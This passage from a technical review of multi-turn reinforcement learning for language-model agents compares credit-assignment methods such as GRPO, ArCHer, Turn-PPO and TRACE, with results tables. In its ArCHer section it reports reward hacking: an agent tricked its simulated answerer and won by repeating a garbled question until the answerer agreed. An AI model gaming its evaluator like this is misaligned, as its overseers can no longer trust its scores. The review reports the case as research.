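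In an idealised form, the successful version is equivalent to weighting the log-probability of each step by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the step's advantage and $\beta$ sets how strongly the advantage affects the weight. Plain cloning gives every step a weight of 1. With $\beta=0.5$, a step that raises the chance of success by 0.4 gets a weight of about 2.2, and one that lowers it by 0.4 gets about 0.45.

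The eightfold figure counts only problems and leaves out the large amount of computation needed to sample from every step. Sampling this way is practical in mathematics because a half-finished solution can be restored just by putting its text back in the prompt.

### A limit on cloning varied experts

The 2025 paper by Setlur and colleagues gives the clearest theoretical case for training language models with rewards. It compares two learners, one that receives $n$ correct solutions from an expert and one that receives $n$ attempts by the untrained model, with a record of whether and when each attempt reached the right answer. Both learners may write up to $H$ tokens per problem, and the reward is the number of tokens left once the answer is correct. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, a solution that reaches the answer after 4,000 earns 6,000.

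An expert may solve the same problem in many ways, some short and some long. A model that clones the expert has to imitate the whole mixture, whereas one that learns from rewards can concentrate on the short solutions. With $n$ examples and a budget of $H$ tokens, every method without rewards loses at least about $H/\sqrt n$ in the worst case, while a simple method with rewards loses at most about $H/n$. If $n$ and $H$ are both 10,000, these bounds are 100 tokens and 1 token, ignoring constants. If $n$ grows in proportion to $H$, the gap grows as $\sqrt H$.

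This lower bound is stronger than the comparison by Kumar and colleagues because it covers every way of cloning. It is also compatible with the horizon-free bound of Foster, Block and Misra, since the total reward here grows with $H$ and the expert varies its solutions. As shares of the available reward, the two losses are $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/n$, which do not depend on length.

The theorem requires the untrained model to already produce solutions clearly better than its own average reasonably often. It also requires the expert to give solutions probabilities fairly close to the untrained model's, so it doesn't cover a much stronger teacher, which is what many developers copy. In experiments on mathematics with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, the advantage of using rewards did grow with the token budget.

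Even with rewards, a fixed dataset becomes outdated as the model changes. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that methods that generate new responses during training did much better than offline training on mathematics and on following instructions. Semi-online training, which lies between offline and fully online training, did about as well as the latter, so a developer with a large store of flawed runs may need to add only occasional fresh ones.

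## How credit is divided between turns, and how that changes which method wins

Rewards help a model learn from flawed runs only if the training method distinguishes good turns from bad ones. GRPO gives every turn in a run the same advantage, so it penalizes a useful early turn whenever a later turn spoils the run.

A simpler version of the support agent shows the effect. The customer again has device A or device B with equal probability, but now the right fix always works and the wrong one never does. The current agent asks about the device in half its conversations and guesses in the rest. After asking, it gives the right fix 80 per cent of the time. Asking therefore leads to success in 80 per cent of conversations, and guessing in 50 per cent. Suppose that GRPO samples these four:

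| Run | First turn | Second turn | Reward | GRPO advantage, every turn | True advantage, first turn | True advantage, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks | Right fix | 1 | +1 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| 2 | Asks | Wrong fix | 0 | −1 | +0.15 | −0.80 |
| 3 | Guesses correctly | – | 1 | +1 | −0.15 | – |
| 4 | Guesses wrongly | – | 0 | −1 | −0.15 | – |

The mean and the standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1. The true advantages come from the agent's success rates, which are 0.65 at the start of a conversation and 0.80 once the customer has named the device. GRPO rescales its advantages, so only their signs can be compared with those of the true advantages.

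In run 2 the question was a good move and the fix was a bad one, but GRPO makes both less likely. It also rewards the lucky guess in run 3. Over the four runs the updates for the two questions cancel out, so the model learns nothing about whether to ask.

GRPO would still get this right with enough runs, because questions occur more often in successful runs. In this example, the gap of 30 percentage points reaches twice its standard error after about 18 runs of each kind. In a 50-turn run, the credit for each turn also includes noise from the other 49.

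Zhang (2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment in *From Reasoning to Agentic* and mentions a software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run. Zhang estimates that the signal for each action is roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise with 100 turns than with one, but warns that no fixed multiple holds in general because the noise depends on the baseline and on how the actions vary together.

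Some developers split a search task into stages and use DPO to compare responses at each one, which does not solve the problem of dividing credit between turns. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* that developers cannot use such comparisons to trace a later success or failure back to an earlier search.

### ArCHer: a critic for turns and an actor for tokens

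ArCHer, from 2024, was an early attempt to give each turn its own credit. It trains a critic to estimate the value of whole turns while training the language model (the actor) to write turns that the critic scores highly.

The critic learns by temporal differences, which means that it corrects its estimate for one situation using its estimate for the next, without waiting for the end of the run. Let $\mathcal B$ be the store of all turns collected so far, each with its state $s$, action $a$, reward $r$ and next state $s'$. Zhou and colleagues minimise two losses:

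$$J_Q(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal B}\Big[\big(Q_\theta(s,a)-r-\gamma V_{\bar\psi}(s')\big)^2\Big]$$

$$J_V(\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal B,\ a\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid s)}\Big[\big(V_\psi(s)-Q_{\bar\theta}(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ and $\psi$ are the weights of the critic's two value functions, $\phi$ are the actor's weights, and a bar marks a copy that changes slowly to keep the targets steady.

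In Twenty Questions, for example, the agent loses a point for each question until it names the hidden object. Suppose the critic estimates the return at −15 before a question and −11 after the reply. With $\gamma=1$, the target for $Q$ is $-1-11=-12$, so the question has an advantage of +3. The question gets this credit even if the agent later loses the game.

Old data remain usable because neither loss requires new runs in the environment. The loss for $Q$ needs only a single recorded step, which any version of the model could have taken. The loss for $V$ depends on what the current model would do, but the model can write a new turn in a recorded state and the critic can rate it without using the environment. PPO, by contrast, discards its old runs after each round of updates.

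The actor maximises

$$J(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal B,\ a\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid s)}\Big[A(s,a)\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log\pi_\phi\big(a^i \mid s,a^{1:i-1}\big)\Big]$$

where $a^i$ is the $i$-th token of the turn, $L$ is the number of tokens in it, and training treats $A(s,a)$ as a fixed number. All the tokens in a turn share one advantage, but different turns get different ones.

At this lower level, ArCHer is ordinary single-turn RL with the critic's advantage as the reward. Jiang and colleagues showed that cutting a task into single turns loses nothing if each turn is scored by $Q^\pi$, and ArCHer trains its critic to estimate that score. When turns are long, an optional extra network can reduce the noise within each turn. To guard against overestimates, ArCHer also trains two copies of the critic and uses the lower estimate.

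### Why the critic rates turns and not tokens

A critic could instead estimate a value after every token, as PPO's critic usually does for language models. Zhou and colleagues prove upper bounds on the mean squared error of the advantages estimated with a turn-level critic and with a token-level one. If a turn has at most $L$ tokens, the token-level bound is $\gamma\sqrt L$ times the turn-level bound. With $\gamma=0.95$, this factor is about 8 for turns of 64 tokens and 13 for turns of 200.

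The difference arises because a token-level critic's errors accumulate from token to token. Such a critic also needs a more flexible network to give sensible values to half-finished sentences. Both kinds of critic need the same data coverage, because recorded runs contain the same text however it is divided. As with the bounds of Kumar and colleagues, the theorem compares two worst-case guarantees, so a token-level critic may do better in practice than its bound suggests.

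### Learning from poor starting data

The experiments began with models trained to imitate sub-optimal data. For a murder-mystery text game, the data were 1,000 runs of randomly chosen legal actions. For Twenty Questions and Guess My City, they were 100,000 simulated games per task from LMRL Gym. For WebShop, they were runs by GPT-3. Most of the experiments used a GPT-2 actor with about 100 million parameters.

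Zhou and colleagues compared ArCHer with PPO using a token-level critic, filtered behaviour cloning, and CHAI. Filtered behaviour cloning kept collecting runs and imitated the best 10 per cent of the recent ones. CHAI sampled five candidate turns from a cloned model and used a turn-level critic to choose between them. The paper presents ArCHer as an alternative to single-turn RL, but it doesn't test the two against each other, because no baseline used single-turn rewards.

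In Twenty Questions, PPO needed more than 100,000 games to reach an average return just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000, which is the basis for the paper's claim that ArCHer is 100 times as data-efficient. That return is low, since the worst possible is −20 and plain behavior cloning reached −16.8 in a separate offline test. PPO improved steadily only when each update used at least 1,024 new games.

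Filtered cloning did much better than PPO with the same amount of data, but it improved quickly and then levelled off even with more data. CHAI also improved faster than ArCHer at first but often levelled off at a lower score, probably because choosing among five turns from a frozen model leaves little room to improve. ArCHer finished with the highest score on the four harder tasks (one of them a version of Twenty Questions with only ten possible words) and matched the best of the other methods on the text game. On WebShop, a GPT-2 model trained with ArCHer outperformed GPT-3.5 using expert-written prompts.

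ArCHer maximises the same total reward as PPO, so its advantage over PPO must come from how it uses the data. If the comparison had included only PPO and filtered cloning, imitation would have appeared to beat RL on these tasks.

Two further tests suggest why. ArCHer became unstable when it stored only the 48 most recent runs, so reusing old data matters. A variant that trained the critic on the total reward following each turn, instead of on temporal differences, sometimes learned faster at first but did not improve reliably, because that total depends on how an older version of the model played the rest of the game. Old data therefore helped only with a suitable way of assigning credit. The paper does not establish how much of the hundredfold gain comes from reusing data and how much from the way credit is assigned.

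Some of the reward came from exploiting the simulator. In Guess My City, another model answered the agent's questions, and the agent learned to trick it into naming the city. The team replaced such answers with a fixed refusal, but in a sample game from the end of training, the agent still won by repeating a garbled question about Taipei until the answering model agreed. On the ten-word version of Twenty Questions, by contrast, the agent learned something close to a binary search.

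### One critic, the best and the worst score

Zhou and colleagues also ran a small offline study on the fixed Twenty Questions dataset. Most versions used a critic trained by implicit Q-learning (IQL), which penalises $V$ more heavily for being too low than too high, and so pulls it towards the value of the better turns. An alternative, SARSA, uses the recorded agent's next turn, so it estimates how well that agent would do.

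They also varied the actor's update. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates the recorded turns, weighting each one exponentially by its advantage, as Setlur and colleagues described for steps in mathematics solutions. The online version uses the policy gradient, in which the model writes new turns and is trained on the critic's ratings of them.

| Critic | Actor update | Average return (0 is best, −20 worst) |
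|---|---|---|
| IQL | AWR | −14.1 |
| SARSA | AWR | −14.5 |
| IQL | Policy gradient plus cloning | −15.3 |
| None | Filtered cloning | −15.4 |
| None | Cloning | −16.8 |
| IQL | Policy gradient | −20 |

The same critic produced the best score with AWR and the worst with the plain policy gradient. The plain policy gradient let the actor drift towards turns unlike any in the data, where the critic's ratings are unreliable, and the agent lost essentially every game. AWR, by contrast, can only change the weights of recorded turns.

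Whether RL beat filtered cloning thus depended on one line of the algorithm. The best version led by a modest 1.3 questions per game, and the paper calls the study preliminary.

### A reward for each turn

When a program or another model can judge each turn as soon as it ends, training can use those judgements directly. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests three arrangements. In the first, the model gets a reward only for its final answer. In the second, it also earns rewards for individual turns, but receives them all as a single sum at the end. In the third, it receives each reward at the end of the turn that earned it. The second and third use the same rewards, so comparing them isolates the effect of knowing which turn earned each reward.

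Their version of GRPO, called MT-GRPO, samples $G$ alternative actions at each turn and compares their rewards. This gives an intermediate advantage $A^I_k$ for turn $k$. The final answers are compared in the same way to give an outcome advantage $A^O$. In a run of $K$ turns, turn $k$ then receives

$$A_k=\sum_{l=k}^{K-1}\alpha^{\,l-k}A^I_l+\alpha^{\,K-k}A^O$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, makes later results count for less. Suppose that in a two-turn run the search finds the right document ($A^I_1=+1$) but the model then misreads it ($A^O=-1$). With $\alpha=0.5$, the search gets +0.5 and the answer gets −1. GRPO would have given both −1 for the outcome.

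The test used a search agent, built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, that makes one search and then answers a trivia question. The turn rewards depended on whether the search ran properly and whether it found the answer. MT-GRPO answered 50.1 per cent correctly, compared with 33.5 per cent when the same rewards were combined into one sum. With only the final reward, training collapsed and accuracy fell to zero, below the base model's 4.7 per cent.

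MT-GRPO does not scale to long tasks because it branches at every turn. With $G$ alternatives per turn and $K$ turns, it needs $G^{K-1}$ runs per question. For $G = 8$, that is 8 runs for two turns, 512 for four and about 134 million for ten. All the runs in a group must also have the same number of turns.

PPO avoids the branching because it has a critic. Wei and colleagues attached each turn's reward to the last token of that turn, and PPO's usual calculation passed it back to earlier tokens. In search tasks of up to four turns, GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, judged each turn's quality. The figures below are average accuracies over seven question-answering datasets.

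| Method | Correct answers (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, final reward only | 35.1 | 53.4 |
| PPO, final reward only | 43.2 | 89.5 |
| PPO, turn rewards summed at the end | 42.9 | – |
| PPO, turn rewards at each turn (MT-PPO) | 44.7 | 99.9 |

Switching from GRPO to PPO added 8.1 points without any new reward, and the turn rewards added another 1.5. Part of that last gain may come from better formatting, since a badly formatted answer can't be marked correct. The turn rewards did more for stability. Over five training runs, MT-PPO kept improving, while the other versions of PPO varied widely and sometimes got worse. The reported score for a collapsed run comes from its last stable checkpoint, so the final scores understate this difference.

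### A better critic without extra rewards

The gain from switching to PPO suggests that a good critic can handle much of the credit assignment by itself. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) kept the final reward as the main signal and changed only where the critic estimates value. In standard PPO, the critic estimates a value after every token. Most steps add one token to the text, but the step between two turns adds a whole web page or tool result. The paper argues that this mixture makes values harder to learn.

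Turn-PPO's critic estimates the value $V_n$ once per turn, after the environment replies and before the model responds. In the simplest case, turn $n$ has the advantage $\gamma V_{n+1}-V_n$, and the last turn $N$ has $r-V_N$, where $r$ is the final reward. Every token in the response gets this advantage. PPO's clipping also applies to the response as a unit, so if the response's probability has changed too much, the entire turn drops out of the update.

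Treating each turn as one step also makes discounting usable. With $\gamma=0.99$ per turn, a reward ten turns away keeps about 90 per cent of its weight. With $\gamma=0.99$ per token and 200 tokens per turn, the same reward would keep about two billionths, so in token-level PPO both $\gamma$ and the related setting $\lambda$ have to stay at 1. Li and colleagues found that $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.9$ worked well for Turn-PPO.

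They tested the method on WebShop and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back.

| Average reward | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
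| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The improvement over token-level PPO is small on WebShop and larger on Sokoban, at 19 and 29 per cent. Where GRPO did not crash, it did about as well as token-level PPO, so the critic's main benefit was again stability. Changing how GRPO normalises its rewards and removing its KL penalty did not prevent the crashes, and more varied batches only delayed them. The team attributes the crashes to the uniform advantage and the noise in comparing a few runs, but did not test these causes separately.

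Turn-PPO needs no judge, no reference answer and no more computation than token-level PPO. But it needs a second network, the critic, which is awkward to train. The critic's learning rate had to be five to ten times the actor's, and small changes to either rate could make training fail.

### Comparing runs that pass through the same state

GiGPO, short for group-in-group policy optimisation, assigns credit to individual turns without a critic. It first compares whole runs, as GRPO does. Then, as Zhang describes, it finds states that several runs share and compares the actions taken there. Suppose six runs of a shopping agent reach the same search results page. Three click on the first product and three go to the next page. If the runs that go to the next page tend to do better afterwards, that action gets a positive advantage, whatever else happened in those runs.

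The method did better than GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop, where a program can easily tell when two runs have reached the same room or page. It uses only the final reward, but it needs states that recur and a reliable way to recognise them. This makes it hard to use in conversations, as is also true of trajectory stitching.

### Critics that see the answer

A developer usually knows things about a training task that the agent doesn't, such as the correct answer or the customer's hidden preferences. SWEET-RL gives this kind of information to its critic, which rates each turn. According to Zhang, the critic can use the correct answer, the rest of the run and possibly the environment's hidden state. The actor sees only what it would see in deployment, and it learns from the critic's ratings through a DPO-style objective.

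Such a critic only rates what the agent does, whereas the expert who saw the customer's screen supplied actions to copy. In the example with four conversations, a critic that receives the device as input rates a guess at 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, which averages 0.5 over all customers. It rates asking at 0.8 whichever device the customer has, so asking has the higher average rating.

However, that average depends on the size of the ratings. Each customer's correct fix rates above the question, and the wrong one rates below it. If training records only which of two turns rated higher, the question beats "apply fix A" for half the customers and loses to it for the other half, so the two appear tied. This problem can arise whenever a preference-based objective uses ratings from a privileged critic.

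TRACE uses the correct answer without training a critic at all. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, keep a frozen copy of the starting model. After each tool call, they measure how probable this copy finds the correct answer, given everything the agent has read so far. Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ tool calls. The remaining gap is $d_k=-\bar\ell_k+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon=0.1$, and the credit for the next tool call is

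$$\delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A call that halves the gap earns about 0.69, however large the gap was, and a call that leaves it unchanged earns nothing. An invented run that ends in a wrong answer might look like this:

| Tool call | Gap before → after | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Searches and gets a list of pages | 4.0 → 3.2 | +0.22 |
| Repeats the search in other words | 3.2 → 3.2 | 0 |
| Opens the right page | 3.2 → 0.8 | +1.39 |
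| Follows a misleading link | 0.8 → 1.6 | −0.69 |

The credits add up to 0.92, the natural logarithm of 4.0/1.6. The total depends only on where the run starts and ends, so the agent can't raise it by adding useless searches.

The search gets too little credit, given that opening the right page depended on it. TRACE therefore gives each call a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two calls, with weights in the ratio 1 to 0.8 to 0.64. The search then gets 0.46, but the repeated search gets 0.27 even though it contributed nothing, so the averaging brings back some of the problem that the formula had removed. Calls near the end of the run also receive a share of the final outcome.

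Finally, TRACE adds 0.2 times this turn credit to the ordinary GRPO advantage. If two of eight runs succeed, a failed run has a GRPO advantage of −0.58, and the useful first search ends up at −0.49. Training still makes that search less likely, but by a smaller amount. The turn credit may matter most when all eight runs fail, because GRPO then has no signal, while TRACE can still reinforce the searches that made progress.

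The agents trained on questions that require evidence from several documents, with up to 60 tool turns per run. BrowseComp-Plus tests this kind of search in a fixed collection of documents. The averages also include three benchmarks on the open web.

| Score (%) | 4B model, BrowseComp-Plus | 4B model, average | 30B model, BrowseComp-Plus | 30B model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
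| GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 26.5 | 33.0 | 29.7 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

TRACE beat GRPO by about 5 points on average with both models and improved earlier in training. But GRPO alone produced most of the gain over the untrained models, and it did not collapse here even though each run could contain dozens of searches. GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole run, which is crude, but a model can still learn a lot this way with enough runs.

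The frozen model need not be especially good. Using a copy from step 200 of training instead of one from the start raised the score only from 35.6 to 36.1. However, the method needs a short answer known in advance. Tao and colleagues doubt it would carry over directly to software repair, where the correct output is a long patch, or to open-ended requests with no single right answer.

| Method | Where a turn's credit comes from | What it needs besides the final reward |
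|---|---|---|
| ArCHer | A critic trained on old and new turns | A critic and a store of past turns |
| MT-GRPO | Alternatives sampled at the same point | A check on each turn, and many branches |
| MT-PPO | A reward for each turn, passed back by a critic | A check or a judge model, and a critic |
| Turn-PPO | A critic that makes one estimate per turn | A critic |
| GiGPO | Other runs that reached the same state | States that recur and are easy to recognise |
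| SWEET-RL | A critic with extra information | The correct answer or other hidden facts |
| TRACE | The change in the probability of the correct answer | A short correct answer and a frozen model |

### When finer credit lowers the score

Giving each turn its own reward can do harm if the reward doesn't reflect what the turn contributes to the final result. Wei and colleagues also split each search run into single-turn examples and trained on them with PPO. Average accuracy fell from 43.2 per cent to 33.5 when the examples used the final reward, and to 29.3 when they used the turn rewards. The models often earned high rewards for individual turns and then answered wrongly. One would expect this failure when single-turn training uses a score that ranks actions differently from $Q^\pi$.

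Two other search agents trained with turn rewards also scored below PPO with only the final reward. StepSearch, which rewards searches that bring new information, reached 37.3 per cent, and PPR, which uses a trained reward model, reached 39.3. The PPR figure comes from its developers, so differences in the setup may explain some of the gap between PPR and PPO.

GiGPO had beaten GRPO in the simulated house and shop, but it scored about 3 points lower than GRPO on Tao and colleagues' search tasks. Two agents that search the same collection with different words soon have different histories, so GiGPO probably had few matching states to compare.

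TRACE is sensitive to how heavily it weights turn credit. Raising the weight to three times the lowest value tested improved the 4-billion-parameter model's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 33.6 to 35.6, but larger weights lowered it to 34.5 and then to 31.1. Looking too many turns ahead lowered the score to 28.9, below GRPO's 30.0. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

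Updating on every turn may also be unnecessary. Zhang describes CARL, a method that updates only on the actions where the model is least certain. In its developers' tests, CARL matched full training with 72 per cent fewer gradient updates.

Transcripts alone also limit what any method can learn about credit. Zhang gives a formal example, which can be illustrated by an agent that succeeds in every run and searches before answering in half of them. Suppose that something outside the transcript, such as the state of a server, determines whether it searches. The same transcripts could then result from two opposite effects of searching. If the runs with a search would have failed without it, and the others would have succeeded either way, searching raises the success rate by 50 percentage points. If instead the runs without a search would have failed with one, and the others would have succeeded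 either way, searching lowers the success rate by 50 points.

To tell the two apart, a developer has to restore the exact situation before the turn, try both actions and compare the results. He et al. did something similar in ALFWorld by replaying failed runs from the first pivotal mistake.

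## What multi-turn training improves, and what demonstrations still add

A developer cannot tell from a higher success rate whether a model chooses better actions at every turn or has only become better at carrying on until something works. The difference matters when turns are limited or when a bad action does lasting damage.

### Gains that need enough turns

Wang and Ammanabrolu measured how much an agent gains from training under different turn limits. Their smallest TextWorld game takes at least four commands to finish. PPO raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 17 to 88 per cent with a limit of 16 commands, and from 5 to 55 per cent with a limit of six.

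The limit on tool calls mattered more in software repair. On SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming tasks, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO scored 3 per cent when limited to 10 calls, no better than before training. It scored 18 per cent with a limit of 25 calls and 22 per cent with 40, while the untrained model stayed at about 4 per cent. The higher limits also gave the model more room for text, so the extra calls may not explain the whole gain.

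Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen3 models with GRPO under a generous limit and tested them under a tighter one. They used four main benchmarks: FrozenLake, a game of crossing an icy grid without falling into a hole; DeepCoder-MT, a set of programming problems that allow several submissions; BFCL, a test of tool calls; and InterCode-SQL, a set of database questions. The figures below give the share of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts, before and after training.

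| Tasks solved (%), before → after RL | Quarter of the turns | Half | Three quarters | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70 turns) | 30.3 → 28.7 | 49.1 → 55.1 | 58.7 → 68.1 | 61.6 → 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT (10 turns) | 34.0 → 29.2 | 43.5 → 48.0 | 47.3 → 56.0 | 48.3 → 59.0 |
| BFCL (24 turns) | 3.0 → 2.5 | 15.6 → 17.6 | 21.2 → 27.0 | 26.4 → 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL (10 turns) | 23.1 → 23.1 | 28.8 → 32.2 | 31.8 → 37.4 | 33.5 → 46.0 |

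With a quarter of the turns, training did not help on any of the four kinds of task. On programming, an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 42.8 to 31.5 per cent at that limit, although it gained 10 points with all the turns. Programming and database tasks can always be solved in one turn. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks become impossible with so few turns, but both models stayed well below the highest possible score.

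Zhu and colleagues found that when the models had many turns, the trained model stayed ahead of the untrained one at every number of attempts tested, up to 128 per task. Earlier research on single-turn RL had found that an untrained model given enough attempts could solve whatever the trained one could, though researchers studying longer training have since disputed this.

### Better after a mistake, but not at every step

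To find out where the advantage comes from, Zhu and colleagues put both models in the same situations, half from the trained model's runs and half from the untrained model's. Each model proposed 16 next actions, and the team compared the average quality of the two models' actions. In FrozenLake, a program can compute every move's exact value, assuming perfect play afterwards. In programming, the score was the share of tests the submitted program passed.

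The trained 4-billion-parameter model did better than the untrained model in only 46.8 per cent of the programming situations and 42.8 per cent of the FrozenLake situations. On average, its actions were no better and, if anything, slightly worse. During training on programming, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331 while the average score of single actions fell by 0.097.

A likely cause of the decline in first answers is that the reward is the same whether the agent succeeds on the first turn or the tenth, so training puts little pressure on it to get things right early. The arithmetic study by Liu, Song and colleagues found a similar decline, and a reward that shrank with each turn reduced it. The model is probably not giving up something now for a benefit later, as the support agent does when it asks a question. The FrozenLake values already account for later turns, and Jain and colleagues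 showed that in this kind of programming task the ideal agent writes the best program it can at every turn.

The result reversed after a mistake. In FrozenLake, the team made a random move that took the player further from the goal. In programming, a smaller model damaged the code until it passed fewer tests. From these states, the trained model chose the better action in 65.7 per cent of FrozenLake cases and 67.3 per cent of programming cases. When each model continued to the end, the trained one succeeded in 51.3 per cent of FrozenLake runs, compared with 38.6 per cent for the untrained one, and in 38.5 per cent of programming runs, compared with 22.9 per cent. On BFCL, the trained model corrected 41.4 per cent of failed tool calls with its next action, compared with 27.2 per cent for the untrained model.

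Injected errors only approximate the mistakes a model makes by itself. Still, one would expect multi-turn RL to help with recovery, because the model trains on the situations its own mistakes lead to. The trained model also overtook the untrained one later in a run, when more has usually gone wrong. Zhu and colleagues did not train a clone or a single-turn model for comparison, so the study does not show that other methods would fail to teach recovery.

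### Likely actions in unlikely runs

Greater consistency may partly explain how a model can do better over a whole run without choosing better single actions on average. Suppose that a task needs 20 suitable actions in a row. A model that chooses a suitable action 70 per cent of the time can produce every action the task needs, but it completes the task in only about 0.08 per cent of runs and has roughly a 10 per cent chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. A model that chooses a suitable action 90 per cent of the time has a 12 per cent chance of completing the task in a single attempt.

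Zhu and colleagues looked for this pattern on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They used the untrained model to calculate the negative log-likelihood of recorded actions, which is higher for less probable actions. It averaged 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the untrained model's own. The untrained model was therefore about a seventh as likely to produce a typical action of the trained model as one of its own, but the two ranges overlapped heavily.

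For whole runs, they added up the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities at each turn:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(\tau)=\sum_{t}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y_t \mid h_t)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t \mid h_t)\big]$$

Here $h_t$ is the history and $y_t$ is the full response, including the reasoning. The sum reached about 228 for the trained model's successful runs and 26 for the untrained model's. A large gap remained between runs of similar length.

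This evidence is weaker than the tests after mistakes. A model's own runs are bound to be more probable under that model on average, because the average of this sum over those runs is a KL divergence, which is never negative. The sum also includes reasoning text, which the comparison of single actions leaves out, so a change in how the model phrases its reasoning would raise it too. The 26 is more informative because it means that training made even the untrained model's successful runs more probable, as one would expect if RL reinforces sequences that the model could already produce occasionally.

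### Training under different turn limits

Rewarding each good action might stop single actions from getting worse, and in FrozenLake it did. Training on the exact values of the moves kept the model ahead of the untrained one when turns were tightly limited. So did GiGPO, which can easily recognise repeated positions on a grid. In tool calling, no exact values exist, and neither GiGPO nor PPO helped much when turns were scarce. GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments of each action were not a reliable signal there either.

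Zhu and colleagues therefore propose a simpler change called BudgetMix. For each task, the training program picks a random turn limit between 10 and 100 per cent of the maximum, in steps of 10. It gives the model the limit and the number of turns left, and a run that exceeds the limit gets no reward. All runs in a GRPO group share the same limit. The model can get the reward under a tight limit only if it acts well early, while a looser limit still leaves room to practise recovery.

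With a quarter of the turns, BudgetMix scored 7.5 points higher than ordinary training, averaged over three RL algorithms, two model sizes and the four benchmarks. Its lead was 5.3 points with half the turns, 4.0 with three quarters and about one with all of them. The 8-billion-parameter model that had dropped to 31.5 per cent on programming reached 45.5 with BudgetMix, above the untrained model's 42.8. BudgetMix also stopped single actions from getting worse during training.

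Some of this gain may come from familiarity with low turn limits. The ordinary models were always trained with the maximum limit in their prompts and then tested with much lower ones, while BudgetMix had also been trained with lower limits. If a developer does not know how many turns an agent will get, that familiarity is reason enough to vary the limit during training, and doing so takes almost no extra effort.

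### Which algorithm and which reward

The gains also depend on the training algorithm. Wang and Ammanabrolu compared PPO and GRPO with RLOO, which scores each run against the average reward of the other runs on the same task. The larger game in the table has four rooms, six objects and an eight-step quest.

| TextWorld success (%) | Untrained | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, small game | 15 | 88 | 51 | 18 |
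| 1.5B model, larger game | 1 | 59 | 0 | 2 |
| 7B model, small game | 65 | 98 | 97 | 79 |
| 7B model, larger game | 28 | 72 | 47 | 36 |

PPO scored highest in every row, which is consistent with other teams' search and puzzle experiments, where using a critic also helped. Another comparison with the same untrained score reports 80 per cent for PPO on the small game rather than 88, but this would not change the ranking. The paper concludes that GRPO and PPO are both more effective than RLOO, but these results contradict that.

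The gap between RLOO and GRPO is itself odd. With $G$ runs in a group, RLOO's advantage is

$$R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j=\frac{G}{G-1}\big(R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)\big)$$

which is GRPO's advantage apart from the scale. A difference of 33 points between two such similar rules suggests that learning rates and other settings account for part of it.

More frequent rewards usually helped. On another set of TextWorld games, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 29 per cent of the time before training. PPO raised this to 41 per cent with a reward only at the end and to 58 per cent with a reward at nearly every step, but left it at 29 per cent with a reward about every three steps. RLOO reached 35 per cent with only the final reward and 55 per cent with either of the more frequent rewards.

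On SWE-Gym, GRPO scored 4.2 per cent, barely above the untrained model, when the agent was rewarded only for passing the full test suite. The agent almost never passed every test, so it had little to learn from. Rewarding the share of tests passed raised the score to 22 per cent, though this reward had an advantage because the paper's SWE-Gym score is that same share. When a language model wrote the tests instead, the score reached only 7.2 per cent with CodeRM-8B and 9.3 per cent with GPT-4.1.

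### How training collapses, and what has helped

Multi-turn RL can also make a model worse. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained very small Qwen2.5 models on simple games, and success often rose at first and then collapsed. The models reasoned in varied ways about each situation early in training, but later repeated the same phrases whatever the situation, a failure the team calls the "Echo Trap". Training had reinforced a few patterns that happened to earn rewards, and the models stopped trying anything else.

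With PPO on a version of FrozenLake with random movement, the spread of rewards between runs on the same task dropped sharply at around update 40, an early sign of the collapse in average reward at around update 90. Once the gradients spiked, the model seldom recovered. Training on shopping tasks did not collapse, perhaps because the 3-billion-parameter model used there did well from the start.

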